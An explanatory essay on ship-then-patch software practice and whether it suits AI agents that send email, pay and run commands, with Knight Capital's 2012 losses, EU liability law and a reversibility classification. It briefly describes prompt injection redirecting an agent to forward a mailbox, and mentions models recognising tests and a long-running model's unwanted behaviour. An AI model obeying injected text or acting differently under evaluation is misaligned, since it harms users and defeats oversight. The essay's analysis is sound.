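# Ship-then-patch software practice and AI agents that take irreversible actions

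## How shipping first and patching later became normal

Ship-then-patch is the practice of releasing software before its makers have found all its faults, then fixing them in later updates. Nearly every phone, office computer and website runs on software maintained this way. The practice developed over several decades, around programs that mostly displayed, stored and calculated things. Software firms now also sell AI agents, which send email, make purchases and run commands for their users. The firms release and correct these agents much as they would a text editor, though it is not obvious that they should.

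Suppose a programming error puts a text editor's Save command under the wrong menu. Some users lose a few minutes, and the maker sends out an update that fixes the menu on every computer that installs it. Now suppose an equally small error gets into an agent that a shop uses to email its customers. The agent matches orders to the wrong email addresses, and in one afternoon it emails 300 people about other people's purchases. The maker can fix this error just as fast, and the agent will not repeat it, but no update to the agent can remove the 300 emails from the recipients' inboxes.

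The correction in both cases is a patch, a change that fixes a fault in software already in use. A release is a version of the software that the maker gives to users. If a release is worse than the one before it, the maker can perform a rollback, which returns the software or its data to an earlier version or state. Patches, releases and rollbacks matter most on the production system, the live system that customers depend on, rather than on the copy programmers use for testing.

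An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by sending messages, making payments or running commands. It is built around a language model, which on its own can only take in and produce text. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, gives it instructions, limits and a list of tools. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and returns the result as text. Each use of a tool, such as running one command or sending one email, is a tool call, and a long task may take hundreds of them. The maker can patch an agent by training the model further or by rewriting part of the harness.

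Agents can also be redirected by the text they read, whereas a text editor only displays it. A stranger can plant a line in a web page or email to make the agent, for example, forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

### Corrections by post

For the first decades of commercial software, makers distributed corrections the same way as programs, on tape and later on floppy disks or CDs. To fix a serious fault after the sale, a maker had to write the correction, copy it onto thousands of disks, find out who owned the program, post the disks, and rely on the owners to install them. The cost grew with the number of customers. For most faults it was not worth paying, so customers waited for the next version, which they usually had to buy. Games on cartridges could not be corrected at all. Firms therefore had good reason to test at length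 before they sent the master disk to be duplicated, a step the trade called "release to manufacturing".

Owners of large shared computers, by contrast, had their own programmers and access to the manufacturer's engineers, and could patch a machine where it stood. An early and influential criticism of patching came from one of these owners, the United States Air Force. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer that would itself keep secret files from users without the right clearance, an arrangement known as multilevel security. The Air Force asked a panel of specialists how to do this, and James Anderson set out their answer in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The panel wrote that patching the known faults of existing systems without a better technical foundation was "futile for achieving multilevel security".

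The panel pointed to one large system that its user and manufacturer had tried to repair after an authorised break-in. Over six months, they made more than 250 changes to the operating system and spent 10 to 15 man-years on the changes and testing. In a second exercise, the intruders got into the repaired system with less than one man-week of effort.

The panel also estimated the costs of attack and repair. Breaking into an unrepaired system would cost an attacker about $3,000, mostly in wages. Repairing all the known flaws would cost the owner about $500,000, after which an attacker would have to spend about $8,000. That last figure generously assumed that the repairs introduced no new flaws. Only a complete redesign, at about $10 million for each type of system, would keep the attacker out.

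That assumption did not always hold. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had managed the 1972 study, had also taken part in a series of authorised break-ins. In *Computer Security* (1979), he described his team's attacks on Multics, a Honeywell operating system that he judged to have the best security design of any the team had met. Honeywell corrected every implementation flaw the team reported, but the team broke in again through a new flaw that the corrections had created. On another occasion, the team planted a hidden entrance of fewer than ten instructions in Honeywell's master copy of the operating system, and Honeywell unwittingly sent it to every Multics installation. Honeywell's engineers could not find the entrance even after they knew that it existed and how it worked.

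A tester who finds no flaws has shown very little, because the next tester may look somewhere else. The panel knew of no test that could show when the last flaw was gone from a system designed without a clear model of security. Security specialists came to speak of "penetrate and patch". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) uses the phrase for the early approach to computer security, in which analysts searched for flaws and tried to remove them, and describes the task as unending in most cases.

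The 1972 panel considered patching futile because it was concerned with malicious users. It observed that commercial designers had assumed any apparent violation was an accident, which was roughly true for most of their customers. This helps explain why patching later succeeded. When users run into faults more or less at random, a patch that removes the nine most common faults out of ten does a great deal of good, but it does much less against somebody who is searching for the tenth. The faults that users met in a 1980s word processor were almost entirely accidental. An agent that reads mail from strangers is open to prompt injection, so it has to withstand deliberate attacks, as the Air Force's shared computers did.

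### Release early, release often

The internet removed the cost of mailing software. Among the first to take advantage of this were the loosely organized volunteers who wrote Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991 and gave away with its source code, the human-readable text of the program. In the early days, Torvalds sometimes released more than one version in a day, a pace no commercial firm of the time would have tolerated.

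The programmer Eric Raymond turned this practice into a principle in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), which advised developers to release early, release often, and listen to their customers. He argued that a fault that baffles its author may be obvious to someone else, and that a thousand users with the source code are likely to include such a person. Programmers still repeat his summary: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If releases are far apart, all those users are left looking at old code.

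Raymond's users were unusual. Many were programmers who could diagnose a fault and often sent in a fix with the complaint. They had also chosen their level of risk, because Linux version numbers distinguished stable releases from experimental ones, and cautious users could stay with the stable ones. Commercial firms that adopted the slogan often released software early without sharing the source code, and sometimes didn't give users the choice of a stable version.

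### Why it paid

By the end of the 1990s, many people blamed the faults in commercial software, especially Microsoft's, on greed or incompetence. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge (not the Anderson who wrote for the Air Force), offered a different explanation in *Why Information Security is Hard* in 2001. He drew it from the economics of networks.

Anderson traces shipping first and patching later to three features of information technology markets. A product is worth more to each user the more other people use it. The first copy may cost millions to make while further copies cost almost nothing, so competition on price alone drives revenue towards zero. And customers who have learned one product and bought others to go with it find it expensive to switch. Each feature favours whichever firm is already ahead, and together they tend to leave one firm with most of the market.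 A vendor that spends an extra year on testing may release an excellent product after everyone has settled on a worse one. Anderson summed up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and called it perfectly rational behaviour in many markets where network economics apply.

Anderson opened the same essay with fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. The American banks suffered much less fraud, and they spent less on security than the European banks did. Anderson concluded that problems arise when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails. Early release fits this pattern because it is rational for the vendor, which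 gains market share while users bear much of the loss from the faults.

Anderson also cited the 1972 report and illustrated the old complaint about penetrate and patch with a numerical example. A product has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find far more, but most likely not the one the attacker has found. Anderson wrote that the defender would find 100,000 bugs in the first year and have a 10% chance of having found the attacker's, but his own rates yield about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. He allowed that one improvement to programmers' tools might remove a whole class of bugs, or that designers might make the security-critical part small enough for testers to find every bug in it, though he doubted that platform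 vendors would accept the inconvenience this would cause the developers they were courting.

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) built a formal model of the incentive Anderson had described. In their model, a firm chooses when to release a product, which determines how many bugs it still contains, and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. Both choices depend on the cost of repair. Writing a patch costs a fixed amount, and the same patch then repairs every copy at almost no extra cost, just as the program itself costs almost nothing to copy.

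Suppose a patch costs $1 million to write and test, and almost nothing to distribute. That comes to $100 a copy if the vendor has sold 10,000 copies, and ten cents a copy if it has sold 10 million. A carmaker that must replace a faulty $100 part pays $100 per car, however many cars it has sold. Because the cost of a patch per customer falls as the market grows, a software vendor with a larger market gains more by releasing a buggier product early and patching it later. With physical goods, in the same model, market size does not affect how much quality the firm provides.

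The economists found that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The reason again seems to be market size. A monopolist keeps its price up and sells fewer copies than would be best for everyone, so it has fewer copies over which to spread the cost of patching and less reason to release early. Meanwhile, people go without a program that would have been useful to them even with its bugs.

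Competition, however, can lead to earlier release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), an earlier version of the work, added a second firm to the model. In that version, the firm whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but its customers are better off overall because they can start using it sooner and the firm invests more in patching. A buggy first version is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that customers got a bad deal. Competition also appears to affect vendors after release. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied flaws shared by several vendors and found that competition influenced how long the vendors took to patch them.

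All of these results depend on copies of a program being easy to repair. The effects of what a program has already done may not be as easy to repair, though this rarely matters with a text editor.

### Patching on a schedule

One more patch may add almost no expense for the vendor, but it makes work for the customer. A company with thousands of computers has to test each update before installing it, in case the update breaks some other program. Around the turn of the century, this work had become a burden for large customers. Microsoft at that time released security updates whenever they were ready. According to Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday*, they came sporadically, and customers had to search through scattered support articles to learn what each one did.

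In January 2002 Bill Gates emailed the whole company to announce an initiative called Trustworthy Computing. He told staff to choose security when they had to decide between adding features and fixing security problems. Gates was the person most associated with shipping first and patching later, and this came close to publicly renouncing the practice. According to Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Windows Patch Tuesday* (2023), the monthly update schedule grew out of the same initiative. From October 2003 Microsoft released its security patches together on the second Tuesday of each month, and other vendors later adopted the same schedule.

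A patch finished just after a scheduled release may wait weeks for the next one, leaving the flaw open. Microsoft accepted this delay to give administrators a date to plan around, but kept the option of an extra release for emergencies, which it used against the Conficker worm. It later added a way to roll back updates that cause damage on customers' machines.

Gates's memo changed how Microsoft wrote and tested software, but it did not slow the patching. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). It fixed another 1,093 in November, which brought the total for the year so far above 5,100; a year earlier, it had averaged about 100 a month (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Microsoft credits AI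 with finding so many. Corporate security teams, who often test updates one by one before installing them, now have more to test.

### The web, and a budget for errors

Users don't have to install updates to a website. Its program runs on the firm's own computers, and visitors get whatever version is there when they arrive. The firm releases a new version by changing its servers and can roll it back the same way, often within minutes. Engineers began to release small changes many times a day, each as soon as it had passed automatic tests, and called this continuous deployment. In 2009, more than ten releases a day was still surprising enough that two engineers from the photo site Flickr put the number in the title of a conference talk. Small releases also make faults easier to find, because if something breaks just after a change of twenty lines, the programmers know where to look.

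Facebook gave this practice its motto, "Move fast and break things". In 2012 Mark Zuckerberg explained to investors that a company that never breaks anything is probably not moving fast enough. Two years later he replaced the motto with "Move fast with stable infrastructure", because Facebook's programmers kept having to stop and repair what they had broken, so breaking things no longer made them faster. By then outside developers were also building products on Facebook's systems, and a broken interface stopped their work too.

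*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, tries to quantify how much failure is acceptable. It starts from the position that a service should not aim to work 100% of the time. The next small gain in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the last one, and users will often not notice it. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell 99.99% reliability in a service from 99.999%. If a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same, raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900. If the improvement costs more than that, the firm should spend the money on something else.

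Google judged its product developers largely on how fast they delivered new features, so they wanted to release often. It judged its reliability engineers on whether the service stayed up, so they wanted to release rarely. The handbook acknowledges that how often Google released software could depend on which side negotiated better. With an error budget, the two sides instead agree on a reliability target. The difference between that target and 100% is the budget, which is how much failure the developers' new releases may cause.

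*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out an error budget for an imaginary game service. The service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks and aims to handle 99.9% of them successfully, so its budget is 1,000 failed requests. Releases continue as long as the service meets its target. If failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and commit to at least one top-priority fix. Halting releases is an effective way to prevent further outages because, by Thurgood's figure, changes to the software cause roughly 70% of them.

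This is ship-then-patch in its most disciplined form. The firm decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate, measures how much occurs, and slows down when it reaches the limit. The method requires failures that can sensibly be added together, and the handbook acknowledges that some can't be. For example, if a contacts application sometimes fails to load profile pictures, the engineers should fix the problem promptly. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, they may be right to take the whole service down while they investigate. Each failure might be counted as a single bad request, even though the picture will probably load on the next attempt and the other user has already seen the contacts.

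### Iterative deployment

AI laboratories adopted the habit of releasing in order to learn, and called it "iterative deployment." OpenAI was using the phrase by November 2022, when it announced ChatGPT as the latest step in its iterative deployment of AI systems. It explained its reasons more fully in a 2025 statement on safety, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes at length.

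OpenAI wrote that it used to picture the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, it makes sense to practice for that moment by treating current systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI had come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and a laboratory learns most from a system that people are using. The company said the principle was meant to improve understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands.

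OpenAI's example of the older attitude was GPT-2, a language model it declined to release in full in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. The Decoder reported that the company now regards that decision as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment in spirit, and that many safety experts had welcomed the care given what was known at the time. The record supports him, since OpenAI published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, watching for misuse as it went. His objection matters because "iterative deployment" can mean either releasing early in order to learn or holding back the larger step until the developer has learned from the smaller one.

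The justification for releasing software early has changed considerably since Ross Anderson described it. His vendor ships early to win the market and tolerates the resulting faults. An AI laboratory that deploys iteratively presents early release as a way to find faults, and therefore as a safety measure. A company can have both motives at once, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart. Whether the safety argument holds depends on conditions that need to be examined separately.

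OpenAI's more recent wording leans towards caution. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI first gave it to a limited group of staff and monitored what the model did. The model behaved in unwanted ways that tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited access. It concluded that tests before deployment "need to be paired with limited, monitored deployment" and with the ability to intervene, pause or roll back. OpenAI still aims to learn from use, but the first users are now employees under observation. "Roll back" here refers to the model and people's access to it, so restoring an earlier version does not undo the actions that the later version took.

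Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that evidence should be required even earlier, before there is anything to deploy. A laboratory would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and admits that the same rigour is hard to reach with AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the sequence that now applies: models are contained in a closed test environment during research, then deployed internally under close monitoring, then released to outside customers.

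## The case for shipping first and the conditions it depends on

Firms rarely write out the argument for ship-then-patch, probably because ordinary software seldom needs it. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Real use reveals faults that testing misses.
2. Somebody notices those faults soon.
3. A fix reaches every copy quickly and cheaply.
4. The fix, with modest repair work, leaves users about as well off as they were before the fault.
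5. The people who bear the harm in the meantime accepted the risk or receive compensation.

Premise 1 is the reason for releasing early. The other four are reasons to think that an early release will do little harm, or that the harm will not fall on people who shouldn't bear it.

### Faults that only real use reveals

A program with ten settings and four options for each has just over a million possible configurations. Testers will try a few hundred of these, and customers will try many more, on old printers and with surnames the programmers didn't anticipate.

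Rare faults are harder still to find by testing. Suppose a program fails in a share *p* of its uses, and a tester runs it *n* times. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*p*. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and about three million for less than once in a million. Few laboratories can run three million realistic trials, but the users of a popular product can run it that many times in a morning.

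But real use reveals a fault when it happens to someone, so the first report of a disk-wiping fault comes from a person whose disk has been wiped. The premise also gives developers an excuse to skip tests that would have worked, and it overstates how much use reveals. Microsoft issued record numbers of security patches in late 2026, which it credits to AI. The patches were for software already on sale, and ordinary use had apparently not revealed most of the flaws.

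Searching the code also has limits. A machine can look for security flaws, but its search won't reveal that half the customers think "archive" means "delete". So premise 1 is true of many faults, including some of the most annoying ones. It supports releasing software before it is perfect, but not before the firm has run the tests it could have run.

### Noticing a fault and fixing it

Premise 2 is easy to believe because people remember the obvious faults. When a program crashes, its users complain, and many programs automatically send the maker a crash report. If a fault affects one user in 1,000 and the product has 100,000 users, about 100 people could complain.

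Other faults produce results that look correct. A payroll program that rounds down every overtime payment may run unnoticed for years. When an agent sends a customer's order details to the wrong address, the shop sees an ordinary sent email, and the stranger who receives it may well delete it.

Firms can reply that they don't have to wait for complaints, because they can compare what a system does with what someone asked it to do. Regulators are also pressing them to act on what they learn. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers selling digital products in the European Union have had to report any security flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after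 a fix or other mitigation is available. The first two deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the problem, so they do little about a fault nobody has noticed.

Premise 3 has held up best of the five. Copying a patch costs almost nothing, which is why vendors in Arora, Caulkins and Telang's model release earlier in larger markets. But a patch helps only the customers who install it, and many delay. A bad patch also spreads just as easily, as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed.

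Websites largely avoid this problem because they run on the firm's own servers. The models behind most commercial agents do too, so premise 3 may suit agents better than it suited programs sold on disks. It is less certain that changing a model will fix the intended fault.

### What each fault costs

A simple formula shows how the premises work together:

**harm = actions per day × share that go wrong × days until the fix × loss per fault**

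Premises 2 and 3 keep the number of days small. Premise 4 keeps the loss per fault small.

Suppose a system performs 10,000 actions a day, and one in 1,000 goes wrong. If the maker takes two days to notice and fix the fault, 20 actions will have gone wrong. The total loss is $100 if each one costs $5 to put right, but $40,000 if each one loses $2,000 that nobody can recover.

The maker responded equally well in both cases, releasing the same patch in two days. A patch shortens the time a fault can cause losses but doesn't reverse losses already incurred. To bring the second total down to $100 by speed alone, the maker would have to notice and fix the fault in about seven minutes.

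The formula uses an average loss, so it treats twenty losses of $2,000 the same as one of $40,000. It also assumes that the share of actions going wrong stays constant. That is reasonable for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker who finds a working prompt injection will use it as often as possible until the fix arrives, which raises the share.

For most software, the loss per fault is close to $5. The user restarts the program, retypes a paragraph or restores a file from last night's backup. These small losses are the best support for premise 4 and explain why so few people worried about it.

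The premise is weaker when the loss lies outside the maker's product, because the maker cannot alter another firm's bank balance or what a stranger has read. It can still offer compensation. A customer who loses $2,000 and receives $2,000 is about as well off as before. Compensation works well when the loss is a sum of money and someone is willing to pay it. It works less well for the 300 people whose purchases a shop's agent disclosed to strangers, since nobody knows how much money would make up for the disclosure.

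### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

These difficulties can arise without an AI agent. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, botched a release of trading software and lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

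Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In 2012 Knight wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Over several days from 27 July, Knight installed the code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

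At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so did not stop. Knight's engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the old Power Peg code as well.

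In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back.

In terms of the formula, Knight's losses were large because its system was making roughly 1,500 trades a second. It lost about $115 on each faulty trade, which isn't enormous, and most software teams would be pleased to stop a serious problem within 45 minutes, as Knight did.

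Premise 1 held in that live trading revealed the fault, but earlier checks could have revealed it too. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have caught the missed server, and that retesting in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. Knight had also had a warning from live use in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC concluded that Knight had reacted narrowly to such events, with changes meant to stop "the exact problem at hand from recurring". Firms that patch one fault at a time can easily react just as narrowly.

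Premise 2 held only in part. Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Premise 3 failed even though only eight machines were involved, all of them Knight's own. The installation missed one machine, and the attempted repair then spread the fault to the other seven.

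Premise 4 failed completely. Knight still owned the shares after the engineers stopped the router, and correcting the program could not prevent the loss on them.

Knight did better on premise 5 than most software makers because it bore the $460 million loss itself, but it did not bear all of the harm. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some other traders got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and some got better ones. None of them had agreed to depend on how carefully Knight installed its software.

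### Who bears the harm

Makers usually deal with premise 5 through the licence. Linux uses the GNU General Public License, which leaves "the entire risk as to the quality and performance of the program" with the user. That seems fair for something its developers give away. Commercial vendors often use similar terms, and many cap damages at about what the customer paid.

These terms are defensible because a vendor that had to pay for every consequence of every bug would charge more and release later, and many customers would rather have the cheaper product now. But few people read a licence before accepting it. Ross Anderson argued that network economics tend to leave one firm with most of the market, in which case there may be no better-tested product to buy instead. Large companies can negotiate, so their consent means more than a home user's.

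Even perfect consent covers only the person who gave it. Strangers who receive a misdirected email never saw the licence, and neither did the traders who dealt with Knight. This was a minor problem for most of the history of ship-then-patch, because a fault in a word processor mostly hurt the person using it. It matters more for agents, because their tasks often involve acting on other people.

Some of those other people have started to protect themselves. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase announced that it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, as Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called them "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Wells Fargo instead changed its terms. Colliander reports in *Bankerna* (2026) that since 24 November its customers have been responsible for whatever their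 agents do in their accounts, including mistakes. Several of the largest US banks, Colliander adds, have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. If the agent's maker has also disclaimed liability, the customer bears the whole loss.

The European Union has taken some of this choice away from vendors. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and its manufacturer is liable for certain kinds of damage caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. As corrected in May 2026, the directive applies to products that firms place on the market after 8 December 2026. Products placed on the market on or before that date stay under the old directive, from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into force.

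In the preamble, the European Union names AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet as examples of software, so a commercial agent should qualify. A firm that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

Several of the rules directly affect ship-then-patch. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so an "as is" clause does not protect it from these claims. Adding warnings is not enough to make a defective product legally safe. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. It counts as having control for as long as it can supply updates, which for a hosted agent is almost always.

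Under the directive, releasing an improved version is not enough to show that the earlier one was defective. This is sensible, because otherwise firms would have a reason to withhold patches. But nothing in the directive lets a patch cancel liability for damage that has already happened. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim either. This could matter a great deal for prompt injection, if the victim can show that the agent was defective.

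Makers keep one defence that closely fits premise 1. They are not liable if they prove that the defect was impossible to discover given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a firm cannot use this defence just because it failed to look. Member states may keep or introduce rules that remove the defence for some products.

An agent on sale before December 2026 may still come under the new rules later. An update makes a product count as new if it changes what the product does in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee and also increases or alters the danger. Replacing an agent's model might well meet both conditions.

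The directive does not settle premise 5, even in Europe, because it covers only some kinds of damage to private individuals: death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work; and the loss of data that nobody uses professionally. A family could claim if an agent deleted the only copies of its photographs, including for the cost of recovering them, but a company could not claim for a deleted customer database. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, so it would not help someone whose agent bought the wrong flight, or the 300 people in the email example. They might have claims under contract law or data protection law, which the directive does not affect.

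ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap where money is involved, and also cites JPMorgan's warning that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses. The EU had also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

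Two proposals in the United States are aimed at third parties, who are not covered by a licence, but neither is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford rank it among the most comprehensive AI bills so far. The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would help third parties take AI developers to court (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

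### Releasing agents early in order to learn

The strongest case for releasing agents early starts from premise 1, which is probably truer of agents than of any earlier software. A text editor has a fixed list of commands, while an agent accepts any request its user can put into words and carries it out through websites and inboxes that nobody designed for it. Testers can build an imitation inbox, but they will struggle to reproduce twelve years of someone's real correspondence. Models also sometimes recognise tests, which makes their good behaviour in them harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally said it thought it was being tested. OpenAI found some of its long-running model's faults only once staff were using it.

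Testing an agent before release can also harm people outside the laboratory. According to Jahangir, the European debate over liability already covers harm that AI systems cause during testing and before commercial release.

Delay also costs users money, which is easy to overlook because they don't know what they are missing. If each of the invented system's 10,000 daily actions saves its user $1, every day of delay costs users $10,000. Two more weeks of testing, even if certain to find the fault, would have cost them $140,000 in lost savings. Releasing with the fault costs $100 when each error is cheap to fix and $40,000 when it is not. Early release costs less in both cases, even though nobody can recover the money in the second.

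People who worry about irreversible actions should take this argument seriously, because an action that cannot be undone may still be worth the risk. Whether it is depends on the figures. If three days of testing would have found the fault, the delay would have cost $30,000, and testing would have been the better choice in the second case, at $2,000 a fault. At $5 a fault, even one day's delay costs a hundred times as much as the fault does, so the accuracy of the firm's estimates hardly matters. At $2,000 a fault it matters a lot, and the firm has to guess before release how often the agent will go wrong, which is one of the things it hoped to learn by shipping.

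Comparing totals also leaves out who bears the losses. Twenty people lose $2,000 each so that many others can save a dollar at a time. The savings are large enough for the maker to repay all twenty and leave everyone better off, if it can find them and is willing to pay. If it doesn't repay them, the case for early release rests on a benefit to other people, and premise 5 has failed. If money cannot make up for a loss, comparing dollar totals is not valid.

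The argument for learning from real use shows that agents must handle real requests before anyone can know how they behave, but not that they must be free to complete every action in the meantime. The shop could let its agent draft emails about real orders and have an employee send them. The employee could then catch the wrong addresses before the emails went out.

Some faults will not appear while an agent is kept from taking irreversible actions. Drafts don't show how recipients respond, and thieves have little reason to attack an agent that cannot yet spend money. To find these faults, a developer may have to allow some irreversible actions before it knows how well the agent handles them. That might justify a few such actions, if someone is ready to pay for losses from mistakes, but it does not justify 10,000 a day.

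## What makes an action irreversible

Nobody can recall an email that a stranger has read, so sending one is easy to classify as irreversible. Deleting a file is harder to classify because the owner may have a copy from a minute ago, one from last week, or one that only the hosting company can open.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) start from what it takes to put everything back exactly as it was. Suppose an agent changes the prices in a shop's online catalogue. The shop can undo the change completely if three conditions hold: it has a full record of the old prices, from a version history or an earlier copy; it has the authority to restore them without anyone else's help; and no outsider has seen the new prices or acted on them. If a customer has already bought a $900 bicycle for $90, the shop can correct the catalogue, but it still has to deal with the sale.

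An action is irreversible when the person responsible cannot undo its effects with the means available. This depends on the person as well as the action. A hosting company may be able to restore a deleted database when its customer can't, and the customer could gain that ability by paying for separate backups.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, which a developer can assign to an agent's tools in advance. The examples here are illustrations.

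| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that leads to an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
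| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Deleting data that only the hosting company can restore |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation is possible | Sending a customer's details to a stranger |

They reserve the word "irreversible" for R4. Under the broader definition above, actions in R2 and R3 are also irreversible, because the person responsible cannot alone restore the earlier state. The broader definition is better for judging patches, because a patch cannot pay a refund or recall an email.

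An action takes the class of its worst effect, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. A firm can lower a tool's class by showing that it saves a copy before each use, but not if the action discloses something to outsiders. The classes also assume that the tool does what the agent requested, as the email tool did when it sent 300 people the wrong order details.

### Compensation and harm

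Exact restoration is a strict standard. Waghmare and Sufi created and then deleted tables in SQLite, a small database program. When a table used automatic numbering, SQLite kept an empty internal table that had not been there before. Few people would mind, but creating a table is R2 in their scheme because the database had not returned to its earlier state.

Compensating for an action can also be ruinously expensive. Knight Capital could sell the shares its router had bought by mistake, but when the orders went out, nobody could have known how much that would cost. Waghmare and Sufi require the cost of an R2 action to be limited and knowable, so trades like Knight's don't qualify. They add that having a refund or delete command does not show that an action's consequences are limited.

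Irreversibility is also different from harm. A shop that emails 300 correct receipts has taken 300 irreversible actions without doing any harm. An agent might pay $2,000 of the shop's money to the wrong supplier, who returns it ten days later. If the shop could not pay its rent in those ten days, the payment did serious harm even though it was fully compensated. The classes therefore do not replace spending limits or a decision about whether the agent should make payments at all.

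### Real actions and sagas

Database designers faced this problem long before anyone built an AI agent. Their basic unit is the transaction, a group of changes that a system makes either completely or not at all. When a bank moves $50 between accounts, a crash must not leave the money taken from one account but not added to the other. One common solution is to log the old values so that the system can restore them if something fails.

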